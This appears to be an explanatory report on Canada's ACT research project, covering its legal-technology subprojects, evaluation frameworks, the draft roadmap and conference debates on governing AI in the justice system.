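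The subproject's plan already included a recommendation from subproject 5 to add AI to dispute platforms to help participants make better-informed decisions. Subproject 5's study of users has no known result. The case for adding AI therefore rested on the technology's potential, without published findings from users of either platform.

### Guided Pathways

Guided Pathways belongs to Community Legal Education Ontario (CLEO). Users answer questions online, and the program uses their answers to complete court forms or draft other documents. By October 2025, CLEO offered more than 103 pathways in English and 73 in French, covering seven areas of law.

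ACT's role was to help evaluate such tools. For subproject 8, Gélinas and the researcher Alexandra Pasca worked with CLEO on a step-by-step evaluation model and tried it on the family law pathways. The model draws on three existing frameworks, according to *Cadre d'évaluation pour l'implémentation et l'efficacité de l'IA*, a working paper by De Cler and Lechevalier for ACT's subproject on evaluation. One is the Drake Framework of Quinn and Raby. Another, by Pancer and Westhues, matches the evaluation to a programme's stage of development, so an evaluator might examine whether people need a new service and whether it runs as designed, and measure its effects only once it is established. The third, by Giampiero Lupo, was made for digital justice systems.

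According to De Cler and Lechevalier, people rarely measure the effects of legal tools, and most existing evaluation methods are too abstract to repeat easily. The model was meant to address this with shared steps and definitions, so that an organisation such as CLEO could compare its pathways with another tool, whether or not either uses AI.

Pasca produced an annotated bibliography in 2020 and a 15-page guide to evaluation in 2021. De Cler and Lechevalier, writing around the end of 2022 or later, described the full model and the family law case study as still "forthcoming". No findings from that case study are known, so it's unclear whether the pathways help people file better documents or get better outcomes.

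At the closing conference, CLEO's Érik Bornmann demonstrated a version with generative AI, which wasn't yet open to the public. He wanted to solve what he called the "decision tree paradox", in which a legal claim requires many specific facts, but a long series of questions makes it harder for people to tell their story. The AI drafts the user's account to fit the legal test more closely and suggests details to add. It also highlights what it has inferred so that the user can correct mistakes.

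The Cyberjustice Laboratory's summary of the talk mentions varying output, occasional wrong inferences and users' own errors, but gives no error rates. In a family case, a wrong inference could put a false statement in a court document, so it matters how often users notice the highlighted errors. CLEO was also working on removing personal details before sending text to an outside AI model and restoring them afterwards, which is difficult when people describe their lives in their own words.

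The Law Foundation of Ontario funded a CLEO project on using AI responsibly in these tools. ACT gave CLEO a way to work with universities on evaluation, but there is no evidence that ACT paid for the pathways or the AI version.

### Tools for officials, lawyers and courts

The subprojects for professionals produced fewer tested results. In subproject 3, van Engers planned to spend the first year analysing INDIGO, a project of the Dutch immigration service. The Cyberjustice Laboratory wanted to know how automated decision support affects people's willingness to accept an official decision. Most of the publications it lists are by the tax scholar Benjamin Alarie and his co-authors, and are about using machine learning to predict tax rulings. These articles may help a taxpayer or tax authority predict a ruling, but they don't address whether people accept it.

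Subproject 4 set out to design a smart contract for collecting debts in France, Belgium and Quebec. Its clearest product is Symboleo, a language that Sharifi and colleagues introduced in 2020 for writing contract terms precisely enough for software to process. The Cyberjustice Laboratory last updated the subproject's page in November 2020, so the subproject may have produced a debt-collection contract after that. It also planned an inventory of failed blockchain projects, which would have been especially useful because companies have little reason to publicise their failures.

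Lederer's subproject 9 dealt with predictions for judges and other decision-makers. An initial search found 93 possible tools. The Cyberjustice Laboratory thought one of them deserved a case study: COMPAS, a program that American courts use in decisions about pretrial release and sentencing. The publications include no such study, but they do include work by Karl Branting and colleagues at MITRE on making legal predictions explainable. The ACT Project blamed the lack of practical testing in this field on legal decision-makers' reluctance. That reluctance may also explain why so much of ACT's evidence comes from tools for the public.

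Subproject 7, on video hearings, has no result clearly attributable to ACT, though Tait had related research under way elsewhere. *Virtual Court Study* (Tait and Tay, 2019) reports a 2018 pilot test of a virtual court. The idea arose in 2017 on a study tour co-organised by the Institut des hautes études sur la justice, which later became an ACT partner. In *Towards a Distributed Courtroom*, Tait, McKimmie and colleagues warn that video as Australian courts use it can isolate witnesses and add to the stress of vulnerable people. The Cyberjustice Laboratory has continued this research in a separate project on virtual and augmented reality in court, which its *VIRAJ* describes as following on from ACT. In summer 2026 the project team was still planning a first draft of its practical guidelines.

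## What did ACT conclude about governing AI in the justice system?

ACT is not known to have agreed on a final set of rules for AI in the justice system. The closest it came was a draft report, "Towards a Digital Justice", which Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa presented at the closing conference in October 2025, but no final version is known to have appeared by early December 2026. Some subprojects reached their own conclusions. One recommended giving marginalised groups a share in decisions about tools meant for them. Another studied a law firm where two prediction tools had fallen out of use, partly because new staff weren't trained on them and the data was out of date.

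### What the seven subprojects examined

The Governance and Policy group's plans, as the ACT Project described them in 2020, were as follows:

- Subproject 10 looked for successful policies and local projects in Canada, the United States and Australia.
- Subproject 11 studied the tensions that legal technology creates for vulnerable people.
- Subproject 12 sought measures of quality and performance that would work in different legal systems.
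- Subproject 13 dealt with ethics, especially how to keep the tools transparent and consistent with human rights.
- Subproject 14 asked what courts should delete from their data, and who may use the rest and for what purpose.
- Subproject 15 covered protection against hacking.
- Subproject 16 was to measure how far the justice system's digital transformation had gone and set out what remained to be done.

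No results from subprojects 13 and 15 are confirmed.

### Inventories of tools and policies

Amy Salyzyn headed subproject 10, which was to last 18 months from 2018. It was to produce a typology of legal technologies that use automation or AI, an inventory and analysis of policy documents that set principles for AI, and a review of best practices for legal technology. The ACT Project lists none of these among the subproject's publications, and their findings aren't known. The list does include a 2020 paper by Jena McGill and Salyzyn on the statistical analysis of judges' decisions.

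Salyzyn and the law student Rei Bajraktari compiled a broadly similar inventory, which lists 92 digital tools that Canadians can use for legal problems. The University of Ottawa published the list, which built on an earlier draft. It isn't clear whether either version was ACT work.

De Cler and Lechevalier, who worked on subproject 12, thought a complete list of AI uses in justice would be obsolete on publication, so they drew a chart instead. One axis shows how much control the user keeps, and the other shows whether the tool helps with a decision or makes it. A search program that a lawyer directs would sit near one corner, and a "robot judge" at the opposite one. New products can be added without redrawing the chart.

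### Involving marginalised groups

Karine Gentelet of the Université du Québec en Outaouais led research on how marginalised groups use digital technology to seek justice. For *Digital technology and artificial intelligence as a tool for social justice*, Gentelet, Mathieu and Bahary-Dionne searched the web in English and French between 2019 and 2021, then conducted about a dozen interviews with people involved in the projects they found. The projects came from 17 countries, including Brazil, India and Uganda but not Canada. For example, some communities drew their own maps to challenge official ones, and others tracked what people in power were doing or spending.

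Working paper 35 turns this research into advice for developers of legal AI. Gentelet, Zumstein and Mathieu, in *Participation of Marginalized and/or Under-Represented Groups*, start from the observation that these groups are under-represented in public life but over-represented in the justice system. They therefore want developers to consider social justice well before access to the courts. Their ten recommendations follow the life of a project:

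- Before designing anything, developers should identify the group and the discrimination it has faced, check how the data represents it, and consult its representatives. They should build a model specifically for that group.
- During the project, a citizen steering committee should take part at every stage and monitor the tool's effects. Developers should take its views into account even when they conflict with the project's original aims.
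- Afterwards, the community should receive the means to take over the technology, such as training or open software. Developers should repeat the assessment before offering the same tool to another group.

The groups should also be able to withdraw, and to exclude partners because of past discrimination or over-criminalisation.

Gentelet and colleagues list the irrelevance of AI among six possible harms to access to justice, and ask whether a social, economic or political response should come before a technological one. For example, if a tribunal wanted to build a chatbot for tenants in a remote community and the steering committee replied that the tenants mainly needed more housing inspectors, the tribunal would have to consider dropping the chatbot under these recommendations.

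Much of this advice comes from projects that communities ran for themselves, but a court has less freedom. It must apply the same law to everyone, so a committee can shape how a tool explains a legal test but can't change the test. The working paper doesn't report a trial of the recommendations on a justice tool. A dozen interviews can show what matters to people in such projects, but not whether the recommended process leads to better tools.

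This line of research continued after the closing conference. In June 2026, the Cyberjustice Laboratory announced a journal article from the same study (*New article from Karine Gentelet*, 2026). ACT had supported the study together with OBVIA, a research observatory on the social effects of AI.

### Readable court records and privacy

Subproject 14 included work on court dockets, the official records of the steps in a case. Researchers developed software for SOQUIJ, Quebec's publisher of court decisions, to make online dockets easier to understand. They also wrote four articles on the AI techniques and a final report on whether the software made dockets more legible. ACT Project's *Working Group 3* marks all of these as "Done" but doesn't give the report's findings.

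A related project aimed to protect litigants' privacy when courts put their files online. A survey of public attitudes was planned for autumn 2022, and a governance framework and privacy policy were planned for autumn 2023. None of the three is known to have been completed.

The privacy work matters more if the software succeeds. Anyone may look up a docket, but the people named in it have some practical privacy if only lawyers can decipher it. A plain-language version helps an accused person follow their own case, but it also helps a curious employer or landlord understand it.

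### Evaluating prediction tools

Dominique Boullier, a sociologist at Sciences Po in Paris, directed subproject 12, which produced the framework in working paper 36. The framework deals with jurimetrics, the statistical analysis of past court decisions. Lawyers often use it to estimate the outcome of a new case.

De Cler and Lechevalier studied a medium-sized French law firm that had helped develop two jurimetrics tools, one for trademark disputes and one for copyright and design disputes. They visited the firm and interviewed its lawyers by video. Their paper gives the number of interviews as three in one passage and four in another.

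Clients had been asking the firm for their chances of success as a percentage. About twenty lawyers and interns helped build the tools by reading decisions by hand and selecting from 80 to more than 100 criteria for each. The firm also used the tools to attract clients, and one interviewee said the machine gave the practice a "scientific varnish".

The tools then largely fell out of use. Only people who had helped build them knew how to use them, and the firm didn't cover the tools in its training for new staff. Nobody updated the data regularly, and the firm had lost touch with the developers. The design tool was also limited because French court decisions don't include pictures of the products in dispute. Some lawyers still used the tools, but mainly as precise search engines for past cases.

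The framework has twelve steps in four phases, with a grid of indicators for each step.

| Phase | What evaluators examine | Example of an indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Needs, intended users and obstacles | Support from decision-makers |
| Preparation | Data and legal criteria | How often the database is updated |
| Development | Calculation method and display of results | Validation on test data |
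| Use | Upkeep, training, business model and results | Share of staff who use the tool |

The grids list possible values for each indicator and leave space to name who will assess it. A colour code shows how easy each indicator is to measure. Green means easy, orange means the organisation would need new practices, and red means it would also need data it cannot currently get.

The usage rate, for example, is an indicator expressed as a percentage and broken down into interns, junior lawyers and senior lawyers. In an invented example, four of a firm's five senior lawyers use a tool, but only one of its ten juniors and none of its five interns do. The overall rate of 25 per cent could suggest that the tool has failed, but the separate rates of 80 per cent for seniors, 10 per cent for juniors and zero for interns suggest that the firm hasn't taught its newer staff to use it. An evaluator would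 then look at the indicator for training. At the French firm, senior lawyers did adopt the tools more than junior ones.

To check whether the predictions were right, the framework compares success rates in cases where lawyers followed the tool's result and cases where they didn't, since a high usage rate wouldn't show this. The comparison could easily mislead if lawyers follow the tool mostly in cases that are already strong, because they will win more of those cases whether or not the tool is any good.

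De Cler and Lechevalier had planned to watch lawyers use the tools and to study at least four more clients of the same supplier, then other tools, countries and areas of law. Their contacts agreed in conversation but never followed up, and they learned from the interviews that lawyers hardly used the tools. Some of the framework's indicators therefore come from published research, and others from their own "intuition" and experience. They call the framework a prototype and invite others to test and adapt it. Many of the indicators' possible values are still "to be defined", so two evaluators could apply the same grid and reach different verdicts.

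It also has no separate indicator for autonomy, although ACT's central hypothesis was that AI would increase it. The closest item is "empowerment", one of several under user satisfaction. De Cler and Lechevalier suggest an index of autonomy would be useful but admit it would be hard to build.

According to ACT Project's *Panel 2*, Boullier said at the closing conference that many systems perform well at first but soon lose momentum because organisations neglect training, updates and the fit with daily work. The French firm is a good example, but two tools at one firm can't show how common the problem is. He also warned of a "division of learning", in which AI companies absorb professionals' expertise and leave them less able to improve their own work.

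### The draft roadmap

The roadmap was meant to bring ACT's findings together. The ACT Project scheduled subproject 16 for 2022 to 2024, and the ACT Project later announced that the October 2025 conference would mark the roadmap's conclusion. What Martin-Bariteau presented there was a first draft, with the subtitle "A Roadmap for a More Equitable Canadian Justice System". ACT Project's *Roadmap Presentation* describes its five parts:

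1. The difficulty of obtaining judicial data.
2. Digital tools for litigants and lawyers, which more people are using but not everyone can access equally.
3. Online dispute resolution, including the Cyberjustice Laboratory's contribution and the public's mixed views on whether it counts as legitimate justice.
4. The digitalisation of courts, including virtual courtrooms and AI, which has been uneven and has no common guiding principles.
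5. Principles for a fair transition.

The principles include that change should be evidence-based, led by the judiciary, rights-affirming and centred on users' needs. Having judges lead protects their independence, because a ministry or company that chose their tools could influence their decisions. But judges and users can disagree, and the four principles don't settle who should prevail. A person without a lawyer may want a short online form, for instance, while a judge may want a longer one that makes the case easier to decide. Gentelet's recommendations would also give affected communities real power over decisions, which is hard to combine with leadership by the judiciary.

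Four other ACT researchers commented on the draft. Fabien Gélinas found its focus on Canada somewhat limiting, but accepted that a narrower scope kept the framework practical and manageable. Jacquelyn Burkell stressed that people need training before they can supervise digital tools effectively. Karim Benyekhlef said that many courts still rely on paper and that different jurisdictions keep repeating the same mistakes. He wanted the report to reach people who could act on it.

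Jane Bailey went further, saying that Canada lacked meaningful public and community engagement on AI and justice, and that large technology companies dominated the discussion. She also raised AI's environmental harm and the hidden labour behind it. Her point about engagement applies to the roadmap too, because subproject 16 listed no community organisation among its partners. Martin-Bariteau told the panel that its feedback would help refine the report, but the ACT Project records no specific answer to Bailey.

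Gélinas also said that ChatGPT had significantly changed the direction and expectations of the earlier research. ACT began in 2018, more than four years before most lawyers had used such a system, and Boullier noted that his team's fieldwork also came before ChatGPT. A 2019 typology of legal tools would now miss the programs that many litigants use most. The French firm's problems with training and updates are more likely to remain, since newer tools also need staff who can use them and check their output.

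In October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, updated its AI guidelines to distinguish permitted, limited and prohibited uses (Vernier, 2026, *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge*). The Council also published a guide to spotting deepfakes in evidence. The draft favours this kind of judge-led guidance, but there is no known link between the draft and the Council's work.

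### Who should control the technology?

Speakers at the closing conference discussed what ACT had learned, what it had missed and where the field was heading. They gave their own views and didn't issue joint findings.

ACT Project's *Keynote Address* summarises Benyekhlef's opening case for national control. He argued that Canada risks losing control of the technology that shapes its justice system, because the United States is seeking technological dominance and China is developing quickly. "Whoever controls the standard of the technology controls the market," he said. He concluded that Canada needs its own rules as a matter of sovereignty, and that its justice system can't depend on foreign technology it doesn't control.

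The argument for national rules is stronger than the argument for national technology. Canada can require any supplier to permit audits or keep data in the country, and a Canadian program can be as opaque as an American one. But rules offer less protection when courts depend on a single foreign supplier that can change or withdraw its product. CLEO's plan to remove personal details before using an outside AI model is one possible compromise.

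The keynote speaker, Mireille Hildebrandt of Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argued that legal decisions are legitimate only if people can contest them, just as a scientific theory must be open to disproof. In her view, the interest in "explainable AI" distracts from this: "Explaining how a system works is not the same as justifying its effects." For example, a tenant's seven late payments might explain why a program recommended eviction, but a judge would still have to give a legal reason why they justify ending the lease.

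### How courts and regulators are responding

The Federal Court asked litigants to declare any use of AI in preparing their documents. In ACT Project's *Panel 1*, Bertrand Gervais, who directs the registry of the Quebec Court of Appeal in Montréal, reports that the Federal Court received two declarations in about 20,000 filings between December 2023 and October 2024. Nobody knows how many litigants used AI, but if even 1% of filings had involved it, full compliance would have produced about 200 declarations.

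His own court instead requires a link to a verified database for every legal authority that a brief cites. This rule is easier to enforce, because an invented judgment has no page to link to. But a link can't show whether the brief describes a real judgment correctly. Gervais worried most about people without lawyers, who increasingly rely on AI but may not recognise its errors.

Salyzyn criticised law societies for often telling lawyers to "keep a human in the loop" without defining what that person must do. A lawyer who skims an AI-written brief and one who checks every citation could both claim to have followed this advice. She wanted regulators to specify whether oversight means verifying, supervising or co-writing. She also pointed out that traditional regulation of the profession does not cover AI systems that give legal advice directly to the public.

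### What did we miss?

Burkell chaired a debate on what had been overlooked in efforts to improve access to justice through technology. According to ACT Project's *Panel 3*, Catherine McKinnon of Justice Canada began with people who can't use online services. She said that more than 90 per cent of Canadian households have high-speed internet, but effectively none in Nunavut do. She also cited a 2025 study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that ranked Canadians among the lowest in the world for AI literacy and trust. She concluded that virtual hearings and digital tools must be one option among several.

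Ayelet Sela of Bar-Ilan University drew on research in American lower courts to identify four obstacles to AI: incompatible data systems, immature tools, low uptake, and rules that separate legal information from legal advice. She thought the larger problem was often the law, and warned that even a good tool could entrench injustice by "automating bad law". A chatbot can tell a tenant that the deadline to respond is in five days, but it can't extend the deadline or waive the filing fee. Sela wanted simpler procedures, more ways for people to get limited legal help, and AI that supports human helpers without replacing them.

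Gentelet said that the discussion often left out inclusion, genuine citizen engagement and a remedy for people harmed by AI. Giampiero Lupo of Italy's National Research Council offered a partial answer on engagement. The people concerned by his projects help shape their design and evaluation. One of these projects aims to help child victims take part in criminal proceedings.

Burkell then asked why institutions struggle so much to put such ideas into practice. Sela and Gentelet replied that public bodies fear imperfect results, and proposed "institutional sandboxes", controlled trials that make experiments less risky. McKinnon added that public trust would first require transparency and education. A sandbox lowers the risk for the institution more than for the litigant, whose case is real, so a trial would also need a quick way to have a person review the result.
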